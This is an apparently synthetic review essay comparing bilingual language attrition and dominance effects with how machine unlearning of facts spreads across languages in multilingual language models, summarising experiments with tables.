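In the bilingual experiments, the type of cue seems to matter. When the final test used pictures, which are linked to the words in both languages, naming something in one language consistently slowed people down in the other. When it used rhymes, one team found harm and the other found a benefit. This pattern is closer to what interference predicts, but it is only suggestive, because the rhyme tests all concerned first languages and most of the picture tests concerned foreign ones.

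### Suppressing a word in one language and testing it in another

The experiments above mostly don't test whether weakening a word in one language also weakens it in others. Levy and colleagues' participants practised Spanish, which weakened their English words, and then took a test in English. To test for spread, the team would have needed to ask for the weakened words in a third language.

The test of meaning came closest to showing whether suppression spreads to a third language. If people reach a word in that language through its concept, and the concept had become easier to reach, then suppressing "snake" shouldn't have hurt its French equivalent. This is an inference from a contested study, but it suggests that suppression doesn't spread.

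Adding a third language to the Mickan experiments wouldn't settle whether weakening a word in one language weakens it in others. Suppose that after naming pictures in English, participants were worse at naming them in both Spanish and Dutch. The weakening might have spread from the Spanish words to the Dutch ones, but the English practice could also have weakened the Dutch words directly, because they were competing with the English words too.

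Category lists avoid this problem. If practising "banana" in English weakens "apple", an experimenter can test whether the Romanian word for apple is also weakened, even though no Romanian fruit words were practised. Vlasceanu and Coman's poster describes a study close to this design, in which practice in English caused no forgetting in Romanian.

A later result makes the poster less convincing as evidence against spread. Vlasceanu, Tachihara and colleagues, in *Lexical Associations in a Native and Non-Native Language Affect Retrieval Induced Forgetting*, tested people in one language at a time and found significant forgetting only in their native language. If practising in a second language causes little forgetting, the Romanian speakers who practised in English may have had little suppression that could spread. This is uncertain, because an effect can be significant in one language and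 not in another without the two effects differing significantly. Mickan knew of only three earlier experiments linking competition between languages to forgetting, those on Spanish, Hebrew and Welsh, and all three tested the competing words themselves. There is therefore very little direct human evidence on spread, and the poster is probably the closest match to unlearning so far.

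## Dominance and the direction of influence in bilinguals

The competition reading predicts that a speaker's dominant language is more vulnerable to loss, whereas the spread reading predicts that the weaker language is. To test either prediction, researchers have to decide which language is dominant, and the answer can depend on the method they use.

### One speaker, more than one dominant language

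Researchers judge which of a bilingual's languages is dominant by proficiency, use or ease of access, and some go by which language the person learned first. These four measures can identify different languages as dominant in the same person. In *Inhibitory control of the dominant language*, Goldrick and Gollan tested 48 students in San Diego whose first language was Spanish and who had begun learning English just before they turned five, on average. At home in childhood, they had used English 22 percent of the time. By their early twenties they used it 65 percent of the time, and on a picture-naming test they averaged 65 out of 80 in English and 53 in Spanish. Their dominant language was therefore Spanish by order of learning, but English by proficiency and use.

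Bilinguals aren't always faster in the language labelled dominant, either. Goldrick and Gollan also reviewed 41 sets of results from earlier experiments, which included blocks where people named things in only one language. In 13 of the 41, people were no faster in the language the original researchers had called dominant, and Goldrick and Gollan found no consistent reason for this. *Language Dominance Affects Bilingual Performance and Processing Outcomes in Adulthood* avoids some of the confusion by treating order of learning and dominance as separate variables in Catalan–Spanish bilinguals.

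"Influence" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a speaker carries a pattern from one language into another, as the Italian speakers did when they became less accepting of relative clauses that English doesn't permit. It can also mean that using one language makes words in the other slower to retrieve. These two effects can run in opposite directions in the same person, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

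### Grammar in bilingual children

The largest body of evidence on carry-over comes from children. *Cross-linguistic influence in simultaneous and early sequential bilingual children* (van Dijk, van Wonderen and colleagues, 2021) combined 26 experimental studies that compared 750 bilingual children with 739 monolingual children and covered 17 language pairs. The bilingual children had started both languages before the age of four and were at most ten when tested.

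For each comparison, van Dijk and colleagues calculated the gap between bilingual and monolingual children in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). They counted the gap as positive if the bilingual children differed in the direction of their other language. For example, English puts adjectives before the noun and French usually puts them after it, so the gap is positive if French–English children put French adjectives before the noun more often than French monolinguals do. The average gap over 113 comparisons was 0.39, which is small to moderate. The gap was positive in 73 comparisons and negative in 24.

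They then checked whether influence was stronger on the weaker language than on the dominant one, once using the dominance labels from the original studies and once treating the language of the surrounding society as dominant. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if dominance had no effect.

| How dominance was defined | Effect on weaker language | Effect on dominant language | p |
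|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies' labels | 0.53 | 0.35 | .037 |
| Same, without one outlier | 0.39 | 0.35 | .152 |
| Society's language | 0.82 | 0.49 | .009 |
| Same, without two outliers | 0.64 | 0.49 | .067 |

The paper's abstract lists society's language as a significant predictor, but this result depends on two of the 118 effects in that analysis. One of the two was a gap of 7.5 standard deviations, which would mean that the bilingual and monolingual groups hardly overlapped. All four rows point the same way, so influence probably tends to run from the dominant language to the weaker one, though the tendency seems small.

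Van Dijk and colleagues also conclude that influence ran in both directions, because the average effect on each language was significantly above zero. But they had left the negative effects out of the dominance analyses, which weakens this evidence because the averages were bound to be positive.

Children also usually hear less of their weaker language, and this alone might make them differ from monolinguals in ways that look like influence from the dominant language. Van Dijk and colleagues describe Spanish–Italian children who chose Italian pronouns less accurately than Italian monolinguals, even though the two languages have similar pronoun preferences. Limited exposure, or the effort of managing two languages, could explain this better than influence from Spanish.

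Dominance compares a child's two languages, but the child's overall proficiency may sometimes matter more. In *On the Relation Between Cross-Linguistic Influence, Between-Language Priming and Language Proficiency*, French examples led bilingual children to put Dutch adjectives after the noun, which is ungrammatical. The effect was stronger in children who were less proficient in both languages. Schmid and Yılmaz object to difference scores, which would miss this pattern.

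Carry-over can also help. Some Spanish–German toddlers in Germany learned to pronounce the consonants at the ends of Spanish syllables earlier than Spanish monolinguals did. Such consonants are more than twice as common in German, and the researchers credited the influence of German as the dominant language. But according to *Constraints on Acceleration in Bilingual Development*, dominance doesn't consistently predict such head starts, however researchers measure it.

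### The cost of switching into the stronger language

Naming experiments suggest that using a weaker language can make the dominant one harder to use. In *Bilingual Language Switching in Naming*, Meuter and Allport (1999) had bilinguals name numerals in their first or second language, in an unpredictable order. People were slower when the language had changed since the previous numeral. This delay, called the switch cost, was larger for switches into the dominant first language than into the second.

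The usual explanation for why the dominant language is harder to return to, when one would expect it to be easier, is inhibition. To name a numeral in a weak language, a speaker has to inhibit the strong one, and some of that inhibition remains a moment later when she needs the strong language again. The weak language needs less inhibition, so there is less to overcome when she switches back to it.

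Costa and Santesteban (2004) found the same asymmetry in Spanish speakers learning Catalan and Korean speakers learning Spanish, but not in highly proficient Spanish–Catalan bilinguals. Balanced proficiency could explain the bilinguals' result, but some highly proficient bilinguals also slowed down equally in both directions when they switched between their dominant language and a much weaker third one. The inhibition account predicts a clear asymmetry in that case.

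Bobb and Wodniecka (2013), in *Language switching in picture naming*, noted that later experiments had not always replicated the asymmetry. Gade, Declerck and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects*, then pooled 73 studies. Switching into the dominant language cost 66 milliseconds on average, and switching into the weaker one cost 53. Their statistical model puts the gap at about 12 milliseconds, with a 95 percent credible interval from −11 to 34. (The paper reports this as a coefficient of −3.0, with an interval from −8.61 to 2.68. The coding of the variables means that the gap in milliseconds is −4 times the coefficient.)

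The true average gap could therefore be zero, or large enough to matter. Gade and colleagues found no sign that the gap depended on how evenly matched people's languages were. It also remained unclear when they looked only at experiments that gave people little time to prepare for a switch, where it should be easiest to find. Occasionally the gap reverses, as in two experiments in *The influence of prediction on bilingual language production* (2025), where switching into the first language was easier than switching into the second.

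A related effect, called reversed dominance, has held up better. When people have to keep mixing their languages, they sometimes become slower overall in the dominant one, including when they don't have to switch. Gade and colleagues initially reported no reliable sign of this, but later acknowledged in a correction that they had overlooked it in the experiments with little preparation time.

Goldrick and Gollan corrected errors in 10 of the 41 sets of results, then reanalysed the part of the data that also included single-language blocks. Their estimates are below.

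| | Dominant language | Weaker language |
|---|---|---|
| One language at a time | 793 ms | 832 ms |
| Languages mixed | 911 ms | 886 ms |

Mixing slowed the dominant language by 118 milliseconds and the weaker one by only 54. The errors made little difference to this result, but it depends on analysing the logarithms of the naming times. Goldrick and Gollan had good reasons to do this, since a few very slow responses can distort an average. Without the logarithms, though, the credible interval for the effect includes zero, so the result is open to dispute. They also found no reliable asymmetry in switch costs.

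Their San Diego students give some independent support. The students read aloud paragraphs that kept switching between English and Spanish, and sometimes said a word's translation instead, such as "pero" for "but". They did this more often when the printed word was in English, their dominant language, even though most of them had not learned English first. So ease of access seems to matter here, rather than order of learning.

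*Which bilinguals reverse language dominance and why?* analysed data from more than 400 bilinguals and found larger reversals in those whose languages were more balanced. This can fit the inhibition account, because a balanced bilingual's dominant language has only a small lead, which takes little inhibition to overturn. In an earlier study of 286 Spanish–English bilinguals, mixing languages reduced the dominant language's lead more in less balanced bilinguals.

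### Priming between translations

In translation priming experiments, a word appears briefly before its translation, and participants decide whether the second item is a real word. A first-language word usually speeds up the decision about its second-language translation more than the reverse. This fits the idea that learners understand second-language words partly through their first language. But most participants learned their dominant language first, so it is unclear whether the asymmetry comes from the order of learning or from the current strength of each language.

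Bilinguals whose first language has weakened can help separate the two. In *Testing for Nonselective Bilingual Lexical Access Using L1 Attrited Bilinguals*, Pu, Medina and colleagues (2019) asked 25 native Spanish speakers fluent in English whether pairs of English words were related in meaning. Some unrelated pairs had similar-looking Spanish translations, such as "egg" and "bone" ("huevo" and "hueso"). The team recorded the N400, a brain response that is usually smaller when an earlier word has made the current one easier to process.

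The effect of the hidden Spanish resemblance varied with how much a participant's Spanish had attrited. A first language's influence on a second therefore seems to depend on how accessible the first language still is, not just on its having been learned first. It is less clear which aspect of accessibility matters, because the questionnaire behind the attrition measure combined most of the usual senses of dominance. It covered Spanish proficiency and use, the age at which participants learned English, their length of residence and the relative dominance of the two languages.

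The frequency of individual words also matters. Pu and colleagues describe an older experiment with words that have the same spelling but different meanings in English and French, such as "four", which means "oven" in French. Priming was stronger across languages than within one when the word was more frequent in the other language. A common word in someone's weaker language may therefore be easier to access than a rare word in their dominant language.

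### When English interfered more than Dutch

In experiments on newly learned Spanish, Mickan and colleagues report that naming pictures in English, the participants' second language, damaged their memory for the Spanish words more than naming them in Dutch, their first and dominant language. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that stronger languages interfere more with weaker ones, since Dutch should then have done more damage.

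One possible explanation is that practice strengthens English words more than Dutch ones. A Dutch speaker has said the Dutch word for an everyday object thousands of times, so naming it a few more times may hardly strengthen it. The same practice could strengthen the English word more, making it compete more with the Spanish word. Another possible explanation is that people searching for a Spanish word know it isn't Dutch, and can rule out Dutch words more easily than words from another foreign language. Both explanations are inferences, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

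The comparison was also between groups, with only 43 people in total, and Dutch still interfered with Spanish in the follow-up experiment. The results are therefore modest evidence that English interferes with Spanish more than Dutch does, and better evidence that a language can interfere considerably with another without being dominant.

### What predicts attrition in emigrants

If the amount of use determines which language weakens, emigrants who rarely speak their first language should lose the most. Gallo and colleagues cite nine studies in which people with less first-language contact showed more attrition, and eight that found no reliable link. This count can't settle the question, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. It is also as hard to separate disuse from competition in emigrants as it was in the German students who forgot their Spanish.

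Proficiency may protect a language whether or not it is dominant. Mickan and colleagues summarise Bahrick's study of people who had learned Spanish at school, in which those who had initially known it best forgot the least. Spanish was a foreign language for them, so the finding is about how much of a language people forget and doesn't show which of their languages influences the other.

In a well-known study, the linguist Monika Schmid examined attrition in German Jewish refugees who had fled to English-speaking countries before the Second World War. According to Gallo and colleagues, the best predictor of its severity in the study was a negative attitude towards German, rather than any form of dominance. Attitude may affect attrition partly through use, since people who reject a language have reason to avoid it. But the refugees' circumstances were extreme, and attitude may matter much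 less for someone who moved abroad for a job.

Gallo and colleagues also quote a description of attrition as a change in the direction of influence, in which the second language influences the first more and the first influences the second less. This fits Pu and colleagues' result and suggests that the direction changes over the years as each language becomes more or less accessible. The description does not show how many emigrants go through this change.

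### Age and entrenchment

People who stop using their first language as children lose much more of it than people who stop as adults. Pu and colleagues put the boundary between the ages of 8 and 13, with severe loss before it and little afterwards. They cite studies of adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between the ages of 3 and 10. These adults identified fragments of Korean sentences no better than French speakers who had never been exposed to Korean. Their brain responses to Korean were also similar to their responses to languages they had never learned, such as Polish.

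Korean was these adoptees' first language, and the oldest had spoken only Korean for most of a decade. Learning a language first evidently isn't enough to protect it. But adoption also cut off nearly all contact with Korean, so these studies can't separate the effects of age and disuse. The younger children also hadn't finished learning the language.

Single words that people learn early seem harder to forget. Marful, Gómez-Ariza and colleagues (2016), in *Forgetting "Novel" but Not "Dragon"*, gave 40 Spanish students lists of words that Spanish speakers typically learn either early or late in childhood. The students practised recalling some of the words, then took a test on all of them. Among the late words they hadn't practised, they recalled 49 percent of those that shared their first two letters with practised words and 66 percent of the rest, which is the usual retrieval-induced forgetting.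 The effect disappeared for the early words, where the figures were 78 and 73 percent.

In a second experiment, 76 students studied a list of ten words. The experimenters then told half of them to forget the list, supposedly because it had only been a trial run, and everyone studied a second list.

| Share of the first list recalled | Told to remember | Told to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Late-learned words | 39% | 15% |
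| Early-learned words | 53% | 47% |

The instruction to forget clearly worked on the late words, but the small drop for the early ones was not statistically significant. Few other results on deliberate forgetting bear on how entrenched a word is. This one suggests that early words resist suppression as well as competition.

This forgetting differs from language attrition, because the students forgot that a word had been on a list and presumably still knew the word itself. The early and late words also differed in concreteness (how easily people can picture what a word refers to), which may account for part of the result. The experiments used only Spanish, so they can't show whether early words in a first language also resist competition from a second. If they do, age of learning would affect how much each word weakens more than it would affect which language influences the other.

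### How far dominance predicts direction

Carry-over is probably somewhat stronger from the dominant language to the weaker one, at least in children's grammar, but the reverse is also common. With outliers removed, van Dijk and colleagues' averages for influence on the dominant language were 77 to 90 percent as large as those for the weaker one. These percentages are uncertain because they leave out negative effects, but they don't support the idea that influence runs only one way.

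Slower retrieval, by contrast, tends to affect the dominant language more. In 78 percent of the 41 sets of results that Goldrick and Gollan examined, the dominant language did relatively worse when people had to mix languages. This is a temporary laboratory effect, so the percentage is not a general figure for how often the weaker language has the larger effect. Nobody appears to have counted how often that happens in emigrants over many years.

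Of the four senses of dominance, ease of access seems to predict the direction of influence best, provided we specify whether the effect is carry-over or slower retrieval. Proficiency and exposure help a little, and order of learning adds little once a first language has weakened. None of these studies suppressed a word in one language and then tested its translation, so the evidence from bilinguals only indirectly supports the prediction that unlearning spreads mainly from a model's dominant language to its weaker ones. Most of that support comes from studies of priming and of children's grammar.

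## Which language's removal reaches which in models

With models, researchers can directly test which way a removal spreads between languages by removing a fact in one language, asking about it in another, and then swapping the languages. Three teams have done this or something close to it, and their results conflict, largely because they set up their experiments differently.

### Facts learned in a single language

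The 55-point fall in Turkish comes from a larger experiment. Xiang and colleagues made five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and taught each one about the invented authors in a single language (English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish). They then removed two authors from each copy in each of the five languages, and repeated this with five different forget sets. The table shows how many points each copy lost, with 95 percent confidence intervals, when questioned in the language it had learned the facts in.

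| Other language | Learned in it, removed in English | Learned in English, removed in it |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 55 ± 8 of 99 | 16 ± 13 of 93 |
| German | 41 ± 8 of 90 | 17 ± 7 of 93 |
| Russian | 10 ± 3 of 95 | 13 ± 6 of 93 |
| Chinese | 0 ± 7 of 82 | 7 ± 9 of 93 |

Removal in English damaged Turkish and German far more than removal in those languages damaged English, and the intervals don't overlap. For Russian and Chinese, the intervals overlap and the averages lean slightly the other way. General damage can't explain the Turkish result, since the Turkish score on the authors the model was meant to keep fell by only 2 points out of 93. But the intervals account only for variation in the choice of authors. All five repetitions used the same Turkish copy, so any quirk of that copy would affect all of them.

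Xiang and colleagues conclude that removal spreads more strongly from languages with a large share of the original training data, which they take to be English and Chinese. Their results support this for English but not for Chinese. On average, removal in English lowered scores on facts learned in the other four languages by about 27 points. The drop was 14 points for removal in German, 9 for Russian, 8 for Chinese and 5 for Turkish.

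Facts learned in Turkish were also unusually easy to disturb. Removal in German lowered their score by 29 points, removal in Chinese by 17, and removal in Russian by 16. By contrast, removal in the other languages never lowered the average score of facts learned in Chinese. The gap between English and Turkish may therefore be due as much to how easily Turkish facts are disturbed as to how strongly removal in English affects other languages.

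Xiang and colleagues also looked for a predictor other than data share. They asked each copy a question in one language but told it to answer in the language it had learned the facts in. The more this instruction improved the score, the more removal tended to spread between those two languages (the correlation was 0.50). The improvement predicts which pairs are linked better than it predicts the direction of the spread. The instruction helped much more when the facts were in English and the question in German (61 points) than the other way round (33 points). This suggests that removal in German should have hurt English facts more than removal in English hurt German ones, but the reverse happened.

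The larger effect of removal in English was clearer in a second model, Gemma2-9B. Removal in English lowered scores on facts learned in Turkish by 83 points, German by 79, Russian by 60 and Chinese by 42. Removal in those languages lowered scores on facts learned in English by 41, 54, 26 and 11 points respectively. Xiang and colleagues also tried gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, apparently on the same model, since the starting scores are identical. With both methods, removal in English lowered scores more than the reverse in all four language pairs, though the difference for Russian with gradient ascent was small (72 points against 68).

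All of these extra runs used a single forget set of 40 questions, so each question is worth 2.5 points. Some of the results are odd. With gradient ascent, for example, removal in English lowered scores on facts learned in Chinese by 79 points, while removal in Chinese lowered them by only 40.

### Facts learned in every language

In the Turkish example, the English training suppressed answers that the model mostly wasn't giving anyway, which is unrealistic for facts that appear in several languages. When Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the authors in all five languages, most of the asymmetry disappeared:

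| Other language | Its loss after removal in English | English loss after removal in it |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 49 ± 10 of 92 | 32 ± 13 of 95 |
| German | 45 ± 14 of 95 | 39 ± 11 of 95 |
| Russian | 19 ± 10 of 97 | 13 ± 8 of 95 |
| Chinese | 8 ± 5 of 100 | 11 ± 7 of 95 |

English is still slightly ahead in three of the four pairs, but the intervals overlap in all four. In a version with only English, German and Turkish, the figures were 49 and 47 for German, and 53 and 43 for Turkish.

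The gap closed mainly because removal in the weaker language affected English more. Removal in Turkish lowered the English score by 16 points when the model had learned the facts only in English, and by twice that when it had learned them in Turkish too. One plausible reason is that training in Turkish has more to remove if the model can already give the answers in Turkish. But this can't fully explain the result, because removal in English damaged recall of the facts in Turkish just as badly when the model barely knew them in English.

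Gemma doesn't fit this pattern. After it had learned the facts in all five languages, removing them in English lowered its Turkish score by 76 points, while removing them in Turkish lowered its English score by 14. With Russian in place of Turkish, the drops were 39 and 9 points. This was again a single run, so it's weaker evidence than the Qwen results, but the gap for Turkish is too large to dismiss.

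### Ten languages and three methods

Farashah and colleagues taught Aya-Expanse-8B the same kind of facts in ten languages: English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. They then removed the facts about two authors in one language at a time. They also removed stereotypes, and the effect spread much more widely across languages. They used three methods: gradient difference, gradient difference with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and negative preference optimization.

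They didn't score the model's own answers. They measured how probable it found the correct one, using

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the correct answer and $|a|$ its length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Dividing its value after removal by its value before gives a ratio, where 1 means no effect and values near 0 mean that the answer has become very improbable.

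Farashah and colleagues describe removal as "largely language-specific", but they also report an asymmetry that runs against dominance. Removal in Russian left English at 0.20 of its former probability, while removal in English left Russian at 0.38. These figures are for gradient difference with the penalty. The probabilities they publish for the other two methods give a different picture:

| | Gradient difference | With penalty | Negative preference optimization |
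|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, after removal in English | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| English, after removal in Russian | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Other nine languages, after removal in English (average) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| English, after removal in each of the other nine (average) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

With plain gradient difference, the average effect is the same in both directions. Negative preference optimization gives English a tiny advantage. Only the version with the penalty makes English clearly more vulnerable.

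That version also seems to have damaged Russian unusually badly. For authors the model was supposed to remember, removal in Russian cut the probability of Russian answers from 0.93 to 0.53, while removal in English cut the probability of English answers only from 0.98 to 0.76. With plain gradient difference, the damage was about equal in the two languages (0.93 to 0.72 in Russian and 0.98 to 0.74 in English), and so was the spread between them. My best guess is that the Russian–English asymmetry reflects a harsher removal in Russian and has little to do with how the two languages are connected.

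Some of the spread is general damage. After removal in Russian with the penalty, English answers about the authors to be kept fell from 0.98 to 0.85, but answers about the forgotten authors fell much further, to 0.19. Dividing the forget-set ratio by the retain-set ratio roughly corrects for this damage, and it raises the forget-set ratios only from 0.20 to about 0.23 and from 0.38 to about 0.42.

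"Largely language-specific" describes ratios like these poorly. Removal in Russian lowered the probability of the English answers from 0.98 to 0.19. Farashah and colleagues also trained a model that never saw the two authors, and it gave those answers a probability of 0.09, so removal in Russian took the model almost nine-tenths of the way to never having learned the facts. Across all 90 pairs of different languages, the average ratio is 0.64 for gradient difference, 0.47 with the penalty and 0.91 for negative preference optimization. The description fits the last of these, but that method would be expected to spread less because it also removed less in the target language itself. After removal in English, it left English answers with a probability of 0.25, whereas gradient difference took them to zero.

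A large drop in one token's probability can produce a ratio of about 0.64, so the ratio doesn't show what share of the facts the model retains. In a thirty-token answer, if one token drops to a millionth of its former probability and the others don't change, the ratio is $(10^{-6})^{1/30} \approx 0.63$. The model has lost the fact if that token is the name of the prize an author won, but if it's the opening word, the model may only be less likely to phrase the answer that way.

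The model's written answers help a little. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's invented biography includes the Prix Goncourt. After removal in English by gradient difference, the model answered with a made-up prize in English but still named the Prix Goncourt in French. After removal in French, its English answer was a garbled award named after the author. This counts as forgetting in English, but it looks more like breakage than lost knowledge.

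### False news and the rebound

Lu and Koehn (2024) ran the earliest of the three experiments, in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, using false news instead of invented authors. They took 100 real news summaries and added a false claim to each, such as that artworks in a museum exhibition contained subliminal messages. They used GPT-4o to expand the summaries into 10,000 real articles and 2,000 false ones. They then trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on the real articles in English and the false ones in a different language for each copy. The languages were English, German, French, Chinese and Russian, which have a lot of training text, and Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian, which have much less. Finally, they asked the models 100 questions about the false claims in every language and used GPT-4 to check whether each answer repeated the claim.

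The false claims didn't spread equally well to begin with. The copy that learned them in Hausa repeated them 82 times when asked in Hausa, but at most 11 times in any other language.

For removal, they used a form of gradient difference with newly written articles, and stopped early if the quality of answers about the real news fell by more than 20 percent. When the false news had been in English, removal in English eliminated 94 percent of the false answers, whichever language they asked in. When it had been in another language, the results depended on the language of removal:

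| Change in false answers when asked in | Removal in English | Removal in the source language |
|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | +11% |
| The source language | −55%, then no further progress | −97% |
| Other high-resource languages | −63% | Little change |
| Other low-resource languages | Smaller fall, sometimes a rise | −84% |

Each approach was incomplete, but a mix of half English and half source-language text removed nearly all the false answers in every language tested.

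Their explanation is that removal in a given language would mostly affect the questions that the model was answering in that language. Before any removal, the model often used English to answer questions asked in high-resource languages. Its answers to questions in low-resource languages more often included the source language of the false news.

This is plausible, but the 84 percent figure can also be explained by damage to the model's general ability. Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on a version of Llama 3 that follows instructions and tested it on maths and science questions. Removal in the source language cut its accuracy from 30 to 7 percent in Hausa and from 64 to 26 percent in Urdu. A model that can hardly answer anything in Hausa will also repeat less false news in Hausa. Removal in English did less damage (30 to 27 percent in Hausa and 64 to 43 percent in Urdu), and the combined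 removal did almost none. I find it surprising that mixing two languages is so much safer than using either alone, and I'd want to see this replicated before relying on it.

Lu and Koehn's strangest result came from removing the false information in 20 other languages, including Spanish, Japanese, Hindi and Aymara but not English or any of the source languages. False answers fell in the three treated languages they checked but rose elsewhere, by 30 percent in English, 25 percent in high-resource languages and 117 percent in low-resource ones. Lu and Koehn describe the false information as being pushed into other languages.

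The rebound may have been smaller than the percentages suggest. A rise of 117 percent would take a model from repeating 11 false claims out of 100 to repeating about 24, though that would still be a bad outcome for a removal procedure.

Later experiments give little evidence that such a rebound is common. In Farashah and colleagues' tables, which cover 270 combinations of two different languages and a method, the probability of the forgotten answers never rose above its starting value. Xiang and colleagues found some rises in their single Gemma run. After the model had learned the facts in Turkish, removing them in Russian raised its German score from 18 to 48. But when they removed facts from Qwen in several languages at once, which is closer to what Lu and Koehn did, scores in the untreated languages fell much more than after removal in one language. When Qwen had learned the facts in all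 five languages, removing them in English, German or Russian alone lowered its Chinese score by only 7 or 8 points, while removing them in all three lowered it by 68 ± 18 points.

Using three languages probably also meant more training, which might account for some of that. The methods differed too. DPO trained Xiang and colleagues' model to prefer a refusal, whereas gradient ascent doesn't specify where the lost probability goes, so it could go to the same claim in another language.

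### Answers in an unexpected language

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, found a model doing almost exactly this. They invented 40 people, each with seven attributes such as a birthday, a job and a religion, and taught Qwen2 these facts in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They then used gradient ascent or gradient difference to remove some of the people in English only.

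Exact-match scores exaggerated both the forgetting and the damage to what the model was meant to keep, because after the removal it answered nearly every question in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. For the people the model was meant to forget, exact matches with the correct answers fell to zero in English, German, Russian and Korean, and stayed at 0.64 in Chinese. When Hwang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether the answers contained the right information, the scores for these people were between 0.36 and 0.64. For the people the model was meant to keep, exact matches also fell to almost zero in the same four languages, but ChatGPT judged at least 90 percent of the answers correct.

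They suggest that a model with closely linked languages can satisfy gradient ascent by swapping English words for equivalents in another language. Llama 3.1 did something similar, answering English questions in Spanish. Llama 2, a mostly English model, hardly did this. The problem disappeared when removal covered all the languages, and it didn't occur when Qwen2 had learned the facts only in English.

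This resembles the competition between "table" and "mesa", where suppressing one word strengthens the other. But Qwen2 also switched languages when asked about people it was meant to remember, so the switch wasn't specific to the forgotten facts. The model seems to have stopped answering in English in general more than it stopped giving particular English answers.

The test was also very small. The scores on the forgotten people are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so the forget set was probably two people and 14 questions. Gender has two possible values in this dataset, and religion and education have three each, so random guessing would get about 3 of the 14 right. Russian's score of 0.36 is 5 out of 14, which isn't much better than guessing. It is therefore quite uncertain how much knowledge survived, although the switch to Chinese is not in doubt.

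Xiang and colleagues' experiment should be fairly safe from this distortion because they used a judging model that compares meanings across languages. In principle, a correct answer in the wrong language should still count. Human annotators agreed with the model's verdicts 89 percent of the time, but with a standard measure of word overlap only 62 to 68 percent of the time in the three languages tested. Lu and Koehn's GPT-4 judge should also be fairly safe.

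Farashah and colleagues' measure is more likely to count a switch of language as forgetting, because it scores how probable the correct answer is in the language of the question. They saw one such switch, when applying gradient difference in Indonesian led the model to answer in English. Since the measure supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, most of the penalty should fall on the first few words, but one very improbable token can lower the ratio a lot.

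More recently, Hwang, Kim and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Beyond Language* that testing each language separately misses how information is spread across languages. They proposed one score for how well removal works across languages overall and another for how consistently it works across language pairs. No one has applied either score to the three experiments above.

### Why the results conflict

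| | Xiang and colleagues | Farashah and colleagues | Lu and Koehn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma2-9B | Aya-Expanse-8B | Llama 3 8B |
| Facts learned in | One language, or several | All ten | One language |
| Main method | Preference for refusals | Gradient difference, negative preference optimization | Gradient difference |
| Measure | Meaning of the answer | Probability of the correct answer | Presence of the false claim |

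The language in which the model learned the facts probably matters most. Within Qwen, with the same method and measure, teaching the facts in every language shrank the English advantage from 39 points to 17 for Turkish and from 24 to 6 for German. Farashah and colleagues taught everything in every language, so it's not surprising that they found no consistent advantage for English. Lu and Koehn taught the false news in one language and found that the source language and English each controlled a different set of questions.

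The method affects how far removal spreads and sometimes its direction. Farashah and colleagues stress that the three methods give similar patterns, and the correlations between them are high (0.77 to 0.92). These correlations show that the same language pairs tend to score high or low. But they don't reflect the overall level, which ranges from 0.47 to 0.91, and they can hide a reversal in a particular pair.

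A language's share of the training data is the hardest factor to assess. Lu and Koehn found that false claims and their removal spread more easily among high-resource languages, and attributed much of the difference to resources. Farashah and colleagues dispute this, because removal in their experiment didn't spread mainly through high-resource languages. Related languages also seem to affect one another more, which complicates any comparison. The models differ in many ways besides their training data, so comparing English in Qwen with English in Aya can't isolate the effect of data share.

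I see Lu and Koehn's paper as an early result that others have since revised. Its main warning, that removing a fact in English can leave it available in other languages, has held up well, but its simple division between high- and low-resource languages has not. The rebound seems to be possible under particular conditions.

### Dominance as a predictor

On the spread reading, removal should run mainly from the dominant language to the weaker one. Results for facts learned in a single language moderately support this. English had the advantage in two of four pairs in Qwen and in all four in Gemma. The main evidence against it is that Chinese, which should have been a strong source of removal in Qwen, was a weak one. But Chinese was little affected by removal in other languages, which fits the prediction that a dominant language loses less.

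The spread reading also predicted that the two directions would become more equal as a learner links "mesa" directly to its meaning. Teaching a model the facts in Turkish as well as English is roughly equivalent, and Qwen's results did become more equal. This inference rests on a loose analogy, and Gemma's results (76 points versus 14) count against it.

For facts that a model knows in many languages, which must include most facts anyone would want to remove, I don't think a language's dominance predicts much about which way removal spreads. The best-supported tendency is a modest advantage for removal in English in reaching other languages, with plenty of exceptions. In children's grammar, influence has a similar weak tendency to run from the dominant language to the weaker one, but the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

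A better test would use models that differ only in the amount of each language in their training data, roughly like the small models Issam and colleagues trained. Nobody appears to have tried removing facts from such models.

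## Whether related languages lose more

Besides dominance, attrition researchers consider how closely a speaker's two languages are related. For vocabulary, this mostly means how many cognates they share. If using a cognate in one language helps preserve its partner in the other, people should lose fewer words when their languages are related. But when a language model unlearns something in one language, related languages mostly lose more than unrelated ones.

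### Cognates in people

*Advantages of visiting your home country* (Casado, Walther and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Baus, Costa and Carreiras in which German learners of Spanish named pictures in German at the start and end of a semester in Spain. By the end they were slower, but only for pictures whose German names were both uncommon and unlike the Spanish ones. When they listed words from a category, they also produced a smaller share of non-cognates than before. These results fit the competition account, but they also fit disuse, because saying "elefante" gives some indirect practice with "Elefant", while saying "mariposa" (butterfly) gives none with "Schmetterling".

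It is less certain that cognates have the same advantage in long-term emigrants. Casado and colleagues compared Polish speakers who knew English, some living in Britain and others in Poland, and found no overall difference in how fast the two groups named pictures in Polish. They point out that the experiments that found slower naming tested language learners. If emigrants' naming doesn't slow down, there is no loss for cognates to prevent.

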